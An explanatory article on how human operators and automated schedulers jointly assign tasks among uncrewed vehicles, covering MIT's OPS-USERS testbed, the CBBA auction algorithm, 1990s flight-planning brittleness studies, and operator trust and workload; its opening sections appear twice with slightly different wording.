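# How human operators and automated planners jointly reassign tasks among multiple uncrewed vehicles

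## Why one operator shares planning with an algorithm

Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles have nobody aboard, but they still need people to run them, often more than comparable crewed vehicles do. One way to reduce that number is to have a single operator supervise several vehicles while an algorithm, called the automated scheduler or planner, proposes which vehicle should do which task and when. The operator can accept, change or reject each proposal. Researchers call this human-automation collaborative scheduling, or mixed-initiative planning.

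Suppose an operator is searching a coast with four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft. The helicopter finds a new target. The operator identifies it as hostile and gives it high priority, so one of the vehicles has to follow it and can't search elsewhere in the meantime. Within seconds the scheduler proposes a new division of work. The helicopter stays with the target, the fixed-wing drone takes over two of the places the helicopter was going to search, and a third place is dropped from the plan. The operator has a few seconds to judge whether that is a good trade. Perhaps the third place is a harbour that a commander asked about ten minutes ago, and nobody entered the request into the system.

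The details of that moment are invented, but the vehicles and duties come from a simulated mission that Clare, Cummings and colleagues described in 2012 in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. The operators identified targets and approved weapon launches, both of which the automation could not do, and shared the scheduling with the algorithm.

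### The terms, and two ways of giving orders

Task assignment is the choice of which vehicle does which task. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, defines scheduling as making a plan that divides tasks among a team of vehicles and sets when the team will complete them. These times depend on the routes, so a scheduler has to estimate how long each vehicle needs to reach each task. It chooses between schedules using an objective function, a formula that gives each schedule a score.

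Replanning usually means making a new schedule during a mission. In the MIT experiments that supply much of the evidence on this subject, it refers more narrowly to an operator opening a newly proposed schedule to compare it with the current one, whether or not the operator accepts it.

Systems also differ in what the operator can command. Under vehicle-based control, the operator gives each vehicle its tasks or route. Under goal-based control, the operator chooses tasks and priorities for the whole team but can't send a particular vehicle anywhere. The operator in the coastal example uses goal-based control, so they can't directly swap the helicopter for the boat, even if the boat seems better for following the target. The advantage of goal-based control is that the operator's work need not grow with every vehicle added.

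One-operator control of several uncrewed aircraft has reached the front line in a limited form. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) described the American baseline as at least one trained person constantly directing each vehicle through all but its most basic tasks. That month the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize challenge for software that would let one person direct a mixed group by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. The challenge was still running on 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Manufacturers are running trials. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports a demonstration by an Israeli drone maker, and its *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports the first flight trials of a French company's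 swarming system. Ukraine is further along. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, software computes collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones, and the operator flies by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, but gives no delivery counts or comparison with other units. Its description mostly covers shared route planning, with little sign of tasks moving from one drone to another in flight. The American company Shield AI says its software did reassign targets among drones, with no human input, during a test in Oklahoma. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) reports the company's claim by way of two other outlets.

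### Why the problem is hard to compute

Planning before a mission and replanning during it place very different demands on the person and the algorithm. Before a mission, the targets are usually known and the information does not change. In one pre-planning experiment that Clare and colleagues review, the algorithm searched for 20 to 30 seconds at a time and a participant could spend up to 15 minutes on a plan. During a mission, tasks appear, move and disappear. Clare calls scheduling "real-time" when the operator and the scheduler can create and approve new plans fast enough to keep up with these changes. In the missions he studied, that meant new plans within seconds.

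A few seconds is not enough to check every possibility. Take four vehicles and *n* tasks, and suppose for simplicity that any vehicle can do any task. A schedule then amounts to writing the tasks in a row and inserting three dividers, to mark where one vehicle's list ends and the next begins. There are (*n* + 3)!/3! ways to do that:

| Tasks | Possible divisions and orderings among four vehicles |
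| --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 6,720 |
| 10 | 1,037,836,800 |
| 15 | about 1,070,000,000,000,000 |

A program that scored a million schedules a second would need about 17 minutes to score every possible schedule for ten tasks and about 34 years for fifteen. Real missions rule out some schedules (for example, a boat can't go inland), but they also add choices about timing that these estimates don't include.

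This kind of scheduling problem is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best answer in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The large number of possible schedules doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since a list of names also has an enormous number of possible orderings and computers can sort it quickly. Clare adds that some algorithms can get stuck on a schedule that no small change improves, even though a quite different schedule would score higher. Practical schedulers therefore look for a good schedule quickly. The one in the MIT testbed does this through a kind of auction among the vehicles.

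### Why the best score may not be the best plan

Even a perfect search would only find the schedule with the highest score, and somebody had to write the formula for the score. A simple one might be

score = *a* × (value of targets tracked) + *b* × (area searched) − *c* × (distance travelled),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the designers set in advance. This can go wrong in two ways. The weights may not suit the moment, as when a commander suddenly cares much more about tracking than about searching. Or the formula may lack a term altogether. The commander's interest in the harbour appears nowhere in this one, so no choice of weights will make the scheduler take account of it, unless someone enters it as a higher value on a particular task.

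A better formula might not solve this, because people often can't state the formula they want. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, noted that airline flight planners care about safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, but that it was unclear how they trade one against another. Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the U.S. Air Force's satellite control network, similarly thought that a person's judgement of a schedule was probably not a simple weighted sum, and that it drew on some information the algorithm lacked. An operator may also just want a workable schedule right away and have little interest in the optimum.

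The pre-planning experiment by Forest and colleagues shows this mismatch. Participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, with instructions that encouraged them to get the most target value in the least time. By those two measures, they made the best plans with an interface that didn't let them change the objective function. They said afterwards that they had also applied their own risk limits and other criteria. By doing so, they may have spoiled good plans, or the two measures may have been a poor test of a good plan. Clare and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. The experiment had only six participants, too few to really settle the question, but it does show that whether an operator made a plan worse always depends on who chose the measure.

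### Brittleness, and what happened when pilots met it

Engineers call an algorithm brittle when it fails in situations that depend on factors its designers left out. The usual remedy is to have a person check the output. A set of studies in the 1990s examined whether this works in en-route flight planning, which means changing an airliner's route after take-off because of weather, traffic or a fault. The studies involved one aircraft instead of a team, but in both cases a computer proposes a plan and a person decides.

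Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four weather problems on a computer test bed. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route on the screen as soon as it detected a problem.

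The third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, was designed to make the software suggest a poor route. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so with its default limits it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storm cells that could easily have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who were shown this route automatically chose it, as did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who only sketched.

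Smith and colleagues summarized this by saying that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and a difference that size between groups of ten could easily be chance. The first problem gives firmer evidence that the design changed what pilots did. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of ten pilots took the computer's path around a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched routes. Most of the sketchers stayed further from the storm, and their spoken comments showed that they worried the forecast might be wrong. The computer's route was reasonable in this problem, so following it did no harm.

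Nine of the ten pilots who were shown the bad route automatically still worked out at least one quite different route in detail. Several of them then found moderate turbulence late in the western alternative, rejected it for that reason alone, and accepted the computer's suggestion without examining it as closely. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he actually preferred the western route. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can affect how people assess the situation as well as which solution they pick. If that's right, people are a weaker safeguard when they review a proposal without having thought about the problem first.

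Some pilots also chose worse routes when they didn't have the computer's suggestions. In the second problem, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than the northern route needed. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind display. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north. In the Cheyenne problem, one sketching pilot flew around the storms to the east and burned 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required. I therefore don't read these studies as a case for manual planning.

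## Why one operator shares planning with an algorithm

Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles have nobody aboard, but they still need people to run them, often more than comparable crewed vehicles do. One way to reduce that number is to have a single operator supervise several vehicles while an algorithm, called an automated scheduler or planner, proposes which vehicle should do which task and when. The operator can accept, change or reject each proposal. Researchers call this human-automation collaborative scheduling, or mixed-initiative planning.

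Suppose an operator is searching a coast with four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft. The helicopter finds a new target. The operator identifies it as hostile and gives it high priority, so one vehicle now has to follow it and can't search elsewhere. Within seconds the scheduler proposes a new division of work. The helicopter stays with the target, the fixed-wing drone takes over two of the places the helicopter was going to search, and the plan leaves out a third. The operator has a few seconds to judge whether that is a good trade. Perhaps the third place is a harbour, and a commander asked about it ten minutes ago but nobody entered the request into the system.

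That moment is fictional, but the vehicles and duties come from a simulated mission that Clare, Cummings and colleagues described in 2012 in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. The operators identified targets and approved weapon launches, which the automation could not do, and shared the scheduling with the algorithm.

### The terms, and two ways of giving orders

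Task assignment is the choice of which vehicle does which task. A schedule, or plan, also sets when the vehicles will complete the tasks (Clare, 2013, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*). Those times depend on the routes, so a scheduler has to estimate how long each vehicle needs to reach each task. It chooses between schedules using an objective function, a formula that scores each one.

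Replanning usually means making a new schedule during a mission. In the MIT experiments that supply much of the evidence on this subject, it means only that the operator opens a newly proposed schedule to compare it with the current one, whether or not the operator accepts it.

Systems also differ in what the operator can command. Under vehicle-based control, the operator gives each vehicle its tasks or route. Under goal-based control, the operator sets tasks and priorities for the whole team but can't command individual vehicles. This means the operator's work need not grow with every vehicle added. The coastal example uses goal-based control, so if the boat seems better suited than the helicopter to follow the target, the operator can't swap them directly.

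One-operator control of several uncrewed aircraft has reached the front line in a limited form. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) described the American norm as at least one trained person constantly directing each vehicle through all but its most basic tasks. That month the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize challenge for software that would let one person direct a mixed group by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. The challenge had not published results by 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Manufacturers are running trials. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports a demonstration by an Israeli drone maker, and its *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports the start of flight trials at a French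 company. Ukraine is further along. In the system that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes, the operator marks an area on a map, software computes collision-free routes for a group of cargo drones, and the operator flies by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, but gives no delivery counts or comparison with other units. It mostly describes shared route planning, with little sign of tasks moving from one drone to another in flight. The American company Shield AI says its software reassigned targets among drones without human input during a test in Oklahoma. That claim reached InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) through two other outlets.

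### Why the problem is hard to compute

Planning before a mission puts very different demands on both the operator and the algorithm than replanning during it. Before a mission, planners usually know the targets, and the information doesn't change. In a pre-planning experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues review, the algorithm searched for 20 to 30 seconds at a time, and a participant could spend up to 15 minutes on the whole process. During a mission, tasks appear, move and disappear. Clare calls scheduling "real-time" when the operator and the scheduler can create and approve new plans fast enough to keep up with such changes. Clare's thesis focuses on missions where the scheduler must produce a new plan within seconds.

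A few seconds is not enough to check every possibility. Take four vehicles and *n* tasks, and suppose for simplicity that any vehicle can do any task. A schedule then amounts to writing the tasks in a row and inserting three dividers, to mark where one vehicle's list ends and the next begins. There are (*n* + 3)!/3! ways to do that:

| Tasks | Possible divisions and orderings among four vehicles |
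| --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 6,720 |
| 10 | 1,037,836,800 |
| 15 | about 1,070,000,000,000,000 |

A program that scored a million schedules a second would need about 17 minutes to check every possible schedule for ten tasks and about 34 years for fifteen. Some of these schedules would be impossible in a real mission, because a boat can't go inland, for example, but real missions also involve choices about timing that these estimates don't include.

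This kind of scheduling problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm guarantees the best answer in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The number of possible schedules doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since a list of names also has an enormous number of possible orderings, and computers sort such lists almost instantly. Clare adds that some algorithms can get stuck on a schedule that no small change improves, even though a quite different schedule would score higher. Practical schedulers therefore look for a good schedule quickly, and the one in the MIT testbed does so through a kind of auction among the vehicles.

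### Why the best score may not be the best plan

Even a perfect search would only find the schedule with the highest score, and somebody had to write the formula for the score. A simple one might be

score = *a* × (value of targets tracked) + *b* × (area searched) − *c* × (distance travelled),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the designers set in advance. The weights may not suit the moment, as when a commander suddenly cares much more about tracking than about searching. Or the formula may lack a term altogether. The commander's interest in the harbour appears nowhere in this one, so no choice of weights will bring it into the score.

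A better formula may not solve this, because people often can't state the formula they would want. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues noted that airline flight planners care about safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, but that it was unclear how they trade one against another. Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the U.S. Air Force's satellite control network, similarly thought that a person's judgement of a schedule was probably not a simple weighted sum, and that the algorithm lacked some of the information it needed. An operator may also just want a workable schedule right away and have little interest in the optimum.

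An experiment by Forest and colleagues shows this mismatch. Participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, and their instructions encouraged them to get the most target value in the least time. By those two measures, they made the best plans with an interface that didn't let them change the objective function. But they said afterwards that they had also applied their own risk limits and other criteria. They may have spoiled good plans, or the two measures may have been a poor test of a good plan, which is the explanation Clare and colleagues lean towards. The experiment had only six participants, too few to decide between these explanations, but whether an operator made a plan worse depends on who chose the measure.

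### Brittleness, and what happened when pilots met it

Engineers call an algorithm brittle when it fails in situations that depend on factors its designers left out. The usual remedy is to have a person check its output. In the 1990s, a group of researchers tested this remedy on en-route flight planning, which means changing an airliner's route after take-off because of weather, traffic or a fault. Their studies involved one aircraft instead of a team, but the work was divided in the same way, with a computer proposing a plan and a person deciding.

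In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four weather problems to solve on a computer test bed. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all of these tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem.

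The third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, was designed so that the software would suggest a poor route. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so with its default limits it suggested an eastern route between two severe storm cells that could have merged. Of the ten pilots who were shown this route automatically, four chose it. So did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who only sketched routes.

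Smith and colleagues wrote that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and a gap that small between groups of ten could easily be chance. The first problem gives firmer evidence that the design changed what pilots did. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of ten pilots took the computer's path around a storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched their routes. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm, and their spoken comments showed that they were considering that the forecast might be wrong. The computer's route was reasonable in that problem, so following it did no harm.

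Of the ten pilots to whom the computer automatically showed the bad route, nine worked out more than one kind of route in detail. Several of them found moderate turbulence late in the western alternative, rejected it for that reason alone, and accepted the computer's suggestion without examining it as closely. One of these pilots said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots and concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can affect how people assess the situation itself, as well as how they weigh the alternatives. If that's right, a person is a better safeguard when they think about the problem before reviewing a proposal.

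The studies give little support for going back to manual planning, because some pilots also chose worse routes without the computer's suggestions. In the second problem, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than the northern route required. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind display. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north. In the Cheyenne problem, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the more sensible western route.

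### Trust and workload

An operator's decision about which proposals to examine closely depends partly on trust. Clare, following Lee and See, defines trust as the operator's attitude that the scheduler will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable. Operators who trust the scheduler too little may spend excessive time replanning and adjusting the schedule. In other fields, too much trust in automation has contributed to deadly accidents.

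Performance can also suffer when an operator's workload is too high or too low. The MIT studies measure workload by utilization, the share of mission time in which an operator is busy with a task. A very busy operator may have no attention to spare for judging a new schedule, while one with almost nothing to do gets bored and tired. Utilization doesn't measure mental effort, so two operators with the same utilization may not find the work equally hard.

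### From flight planning to teams of vehicles

The flight-planning test bed grew out of a simulator study of five airline crews. Smith, Layton and McCoy used the study to work out what such a tool should do (*Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*). Around 2000, other researchers began studying human-guided search, in which a person steers an optimization algorithm through problems such as vehicle routing, and found that the person's interventions could improve the results. In most of this work, people planned in advance, with fixed information and minutes or more to think.

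Researchers at MIT applied the idea to several vehicles at once, on a timescale of seconds. Their testbed is OPS-USERS, the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where "UxV" means any type of uncrewed vehicle. MIT built it with the company Aurora Flight Sciences. Mary Cummings's Humans and Automation Laboratory studied the operators, and Jonathan How's Aerospace Controls Laboratory worked on the vehicles' planning. Clare credits Aurora and How's laboratory with supporting the system. The Office of Naval Research and a U.S. defense fellowship paid for Clare's graduate study. Some of the same people built the testbed and ran the experiments on it, which is a reason for caution when their results favour the design. The experiments put operators in a simulated command centre, but the same displays have also been used to control small real aircraft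 and ground vehicles.

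## How the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves

OPS-USERS splits scheduling into two layers, which Cummings, How and colleagues call strategic and tactical in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. At the strategic level, the operator and a program at the ground station decide which tasks the team should do, and the plan is the list of tasks that the operator has approved. At the tactical level, the vehicles divide that list among themselves, and the plan gives each one a timetable.

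The central mission manager, a program at the ground station, tests whether the vehicles can fit in a given set of tasks and shows the operator the resulting schedule. This schedule is a forecast, which the program produces by running its own copy of the vehicles' task planner. Clare and colleagues explain that the score of a proposed plan depends on a prediction of how the vehicles will bid for the tasks. Once the operator approves, the ground station sends out only a prioritized list of tasks. Each vehicle carries a processor with a planning module, and these modules settle the assignments by exchanging messages.

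| Change during a mission | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Adding tasks to the team's plan or leaving them out | The operator, by approving a schedule |
| Labelling a target hostile, firing on it | The operator |
| Moving an approved task to another vehicle | The vehicles |
| Routes and avoiding obstacles | The vehicles |
| When to refuel, including earlier than planned | The vehicles |
| Where to search in spare time | The vehicles, unless the operator adds a search task |

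On the imaginary coast, then, the helicopter and the boat could swap jobs without asking anyone.

Vehicles in OPS-USERS are slower to start new tasks, because the team can't act on them until the operator approves a plan that contains them. This affects tracking because the vehicles don't usually follow a target continuously. When a vehicle leaves a target, it creates a new tracking task for later, at a time that depends on how quickly the estimate of the target's position becomes outdated. Cummings and colleagues suggest that when operators rarely approve plans, the wait for approval may delay tracking and attacks, and that the vehicles spend this time searching.

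### The auction

The vehicles use the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). CBBA runs an auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle records the highest bid it knows of for each task and updates that record from its neighbours' messages. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each vehicle builds a bundle, which is a list of tasks in the order it added them. For every task outside its bundle, the vehicle calculates a bid, which is how much its own score would rise if it inserted the task at the best point in its route. It skips any task for which it knows of a higher bid, adds the task with its largest remaining bid, and recalculates its bids with the longer route. It stops when the bundle is full or when no task remains that it could win. This method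 is greedy because the vehicle takes the best next task each time without checking whether a different combination would score more.

In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange their records and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task removes it and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids for a route that included the lost task. It then returns to the first phase to add tasks in their place. The process ends when further messages change nothing.

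A common scoring formula gives less credit for late arrivals:

score of a route = sum, over its tasks, of *v* × λ^*t*

bid for a task = score of the route with the task − score of the route without it

Here *v* is the value of a task, *t* is the time at which the vehicle reaches it along that route, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The somewhat different formula in the original OPS-USERS favored plans with more tasks, weighted by priority, and less time lost in switching between vehicles.

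Suppose two vehicles are on a straight road, vehicle 1 at kilometre 0 and vehicle 2 at kilometre 10. Tasks A, B and C lie at kilometres 2, 6 and 9. Each task is worth 100 × 0.9^d, where d is the distance in kilometres travelled to reach it, and each vehicle can take at most two tasks.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of each task if visited first | A 81.0, B 53.1, C 38.7 | A 43.0, B 65.6, C 90.0 |
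| First task added | A | C |
| Second task added | B, with a bid of 53.1 | B, with a bid of 65.6 |
| After they exchange bids | keeps A, drops B | keeps C and B |

Vehicle 2 passes C on its way to B, so adding C first doesn't lower its bid for B. Vehicle 1 now has a free place, but it can't beat 65.6 for B or 90.0 for C, so the bidding stops. The total is 81.0 + 90.0 + 65.6 = 236.6, compared with 224.1 if vehicle 1 had kept B. The vehicles needed to exchange only their bids, not their positions, to reach the better division.

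B was the last task in vehicle 1's bundle, so the vehicle lost no other tasks with it. To see why a vehicle must also drop any tasks it added after the lost one, suppose vehicle 1 can hold three tasks and a fourth task, D, lies behind it at kilometre −3. Vehicle 1 adds D after A and B with a bid of only 20.6, because it would have to drive 15 kilometres in total to reach D by way of B. When vehicle 2 wins B, vehicle 1 drops D as well and bids again. It can now reach D straight after A, in 7 kilometres, so its new bid is 47.8. If it had kept its old bid, a third vehicle could have taken D with a bid of 25, even though vehicle 1 was much better placed.

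### What the algorithm guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that the vehicles always reach an assignment without conflicts if the amount a task adds to a bundle's score never rises as the bundle grows. Task D meets this condition in the example, since it adds 72.9 to vehicle 1's score when it is the only task in the bundle, 47.8 after A, and 20.6 after A and B.

Under this condition, the highest opening bid in the team can never lose, because other vehicles' bids can only stay level or fall as they take on more tasks. Once that bid has reached every vehicle, its task is settled, and the same argument then applies to the highest remaining bid. The guarantee also requires a network in which every vehicle can send messages to every other, directly or through relays.

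Some natural scores break the condition. Suppose a score subtracts 1 point for each kilometre travelled, and two places worth 12 points each lie side by side 10 kilometres away. Visiting the first adds 2 points, but then visiting the second adds nearly 12 because it requires almost no extra travel. With scores like these, the vehicles may keep outbidding each other and never agree.

When the condition holds, the final score is also at least half the best possible score. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives this bound for "max-sum" problems, in which the team's score is the sum of the vehicles' scores. The bound therefore doesn't apply when a commander mainly cares about how soon the last task is finished. A plan can also meet the bound and still be bad if the scoring formula is poor or the estimates are wrong.

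Even in a simple case, the total score can be close to half the best possible. Suppose a helicopter and a boat can each take one task. The helicopter bids 100 to search a harbour and the boat bids 99. The other task is to search an inland village, which is worth 99 to the helicopter and which the boat can't reach. The helicopter wins the harbour and the boat gets nothing, for a total of 100. Sending the boat to the harbour and the helicopter inland would have scored 198. The algorithm has no step in which the helicopter gives up a task it is winning to raise the team's total.

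The greedy method is fast. With ten tasks, a vehicle that builds a complete bundle from scratch scores only 220 candidate routes, a tiny fraction of the possible schedules. The bidding can take several rounds, but the total work grows only polynomially with the numbers of vehicles and tasks. Cummings and colleagues report that their version planned for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second.

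### One central planner or many small ones

A single computer could have done all of this planning, but Cummings and colleagues give several reasons for spreading it across the vehicles. Vehicles that swap tasks directly don't have to wait for the ground station or a person, and they can carry out their plans when the link to the ground fails. Each additional vehicle adds computing power, and if one is lost, the others can keep planning. These arguments are sensible, but the team's experiment used the same planner throughout, so it didn't compare that planner's speed or reliability with a central planner's.

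A central planner can use information from the whole team at once, which helps when vehicles have to coordinate closely. In principle it could also find the best schedule, but with more than a handful of tasks it would usually have to approximate too. The central mission manager in OPS-USERS approximates because it runs a centralized version of the same task planner.

Spreading the planning across the vehicles makes the team depend less on the ground link but more on the links between vehicles. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested several decentralized methods in simulation, including ACBBA, an asynchronous version of CBBA in which vehicles don't have to bid in step. In one test, four stationary robots had up to 500 rounds of messages to divide ten known targets and then keep the same division for more than ten rounds. With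 perfect communication, ACBBA succeeded in 98 of 100 trials. When each message had a 50% chance of getting lost, it succeeded in 9. The robots reached a complete division without conflicts in 35 of those trials, but most of these divisions didn't last.

Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials, even with half the messages lost. In both, each robot works out its teammates' assignments as well as its own. One of them, DMCHBA, amounts to a central planner copied onto every robot, and it needs no bids if the copies start from the same information. Lost messages couldn't affect it in this stationary test because every robot knew all the targets and starting positions. But in simulated missions with moving robots and poor communication, robots using DMCHBA made about 1.7 visits per mission to targets that a teammate had already reached.

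Lott and Honary also compared the routes, using the 68 trials with perfect communication in which all five methods in the stationary test succeeded. The longest route for any one robot had a median of 40 steps under ACBBA and 21 under the best method, a genetic algorithm that needed about 15 times as much computing. ACBBA's bids counted only added distance, so nothing kept it from assigning too many targets to one robot. The gap in total distance was smaller, with medians of 61.5 and 50 steps. The gap in longest route was also smaller once the robots were moving and could keep revising their plans, with averages of 26.9 steps under ACBBA and 24.5 under the genetic algorithm across the conditions with poor communication. Lott and Honary didn't include an ordinary central planner, so their results don't show what a team loses by not using one.

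When Lott and Honary limited how many tasks each vehicle could plan ahead with ACBBA, trying limits between 2 and 12, a limit of two worked best. Cummings and colleagues, however, count the ability to plan several tasks ahead as an advantage of CBBA. Longer plans are probably most useful when there are deadlines, priorities or fuel limits, and Lott and Honary's robots had none of these. Short plans also took much less computing time. With 50 targets, ACBBA used a median of 310 seconds in the stationary test, where bundles could include every target, but about a quarter of a second over a whole mission with the two-task limit.

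### Versions for missions that change

The original CBBA works in synchronized rounds, which suits a fixed list of tasks better than a mission in which tasks keep appearing. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) adapted the asynchronous version for real-time use, and much recent work has the same aim. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) treats how quickly vehicles reach agreement again as critical when tasks appear or change mid-mission, and points to a variant that replans only part of the assignment.

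Other versions try to avoid unnecessary messages and calculations. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) has vehicles broadcast in response to events. According to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, this cut communication by 52% and produced equally good assignments. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests an ACBBA implementation that can add a new task while keeping the parts of the plan that are still valid, and that lets a robot sleep when it has nothing new to act on. Both versions would suit a system where an operator adds search tasks one at a time.

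When a vehicle loses a task, a rival method called Performance Impact removes only that task, then keeps and rescores the rest. In Lott and Honary's stationary test, it was less stable than ACBBA, with 70 successes in 100 trials under perfect communication. Keeping more of the old plan therefore doesn't guarantee a steadier one, although the two methods differ in other ways and the repair rule may not be the cause of the lower stability.

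Some versions of CBBA handle tasks or scores that the ordinary algorithm can't. For satellites, *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adjusts bids when the scores would otherwise break the convergence condition. Ordinary CBBA also treats tasks as separate, but in a real mission one task may be worth doing only if another vehicle does a second one. Whitten, in *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, built a version that respects such links. In a simulation of a complex mission, its assignments scored up to three times as high as those of ordinary CBBA. Ordinary CBBA also gives each task to only one vehicle, and *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a separate extension for tasks that need several at once.

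### Why distant areas go unsearched

The auction covers only tasks on the approved list, so the vehicles need another way to search for undiscovered targets. An OPS-USERS vehicle that has to leave at once for its next task takes the quickest route there. If it has time to spare, it either circles or searches, depending on what the operator chose for that vehicle before the mission.

The search uses a map divided into cells, each with a probability *p* of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of a cell, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *f*). Because targets move, some probability spreads from each cell to its neighbours over time. Each vehicle compares the possible paths over its next few waypoints and picks the one with the highest combined probability of revealing a target. It doesn't count cells that a teammate's planned path already covers.

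In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, "the next few waypoints" meant four. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of waypoints, and the vehicles had to replan once a second. If a vehicle could go in eight directions at each waypoint, it would have 4,096 possible paths with four waypoints and nearly 17 million with eight.

Nothing beyond the fourth waypoint affects a vehicle's choice of where to search. A vehicle can therefore keep returning to ground it searched a few minutes ago, where the probability of a target has risen slightly, while a large unsearched bay lies just beyond that limit. An operator who notices this can create a search task in the bay. The task is auctioned like any other, and the vehicle that wins it is assigned to go there.

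A better search algorithm can also help. Whitten compared the OPS-USERS search with a global one that used more information and looked further ahead, both with and without a simulated human operator. The global search found more targets. Clare describes human guidance and global search as two ways of extending the same "effective planning horizon". Operators may therefore help OPS-USERS partly by making up for its short-sighted search, and they might add less to a system that already looks further ahead.

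## What the operator sees and can change

OPS-USERS has one screen for following the mission and another for approving schedules, because a new search task takes effect only once the operator approves a schedule that contains it.

### The mission

In the version Clare and colleagues used, an operator and the four vehicles of the coastal example had 20 minutes to search an area of land and sea, track the targets they found and destroy the hostile ones. The two unarmed aircraft and the boat did the searching. Ten targets, all tanks or boats, moved slowly along paths the operator didn't know. Three were friendly, three were hostile, and four were unknown until intelligence arrived. The simulated sensors never missed a target within their range and never gave a false alarm, so in that respect the search was easier than a real one.

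The main screen is a map with icons for vehicles, targets and search tasks. Grey shading marks where undiscovered targets may be. The screen also has a timeline, a graph of the scheduler's scores, and a chat box through which a simulated command centre sends orders, intelligence and questions. In half the missions, the orders changed every five minutes. The operator first had to cover as much area as possible, then search two particular quarters of the map, then track every known target closely, and finally destroy all the hostile ones.

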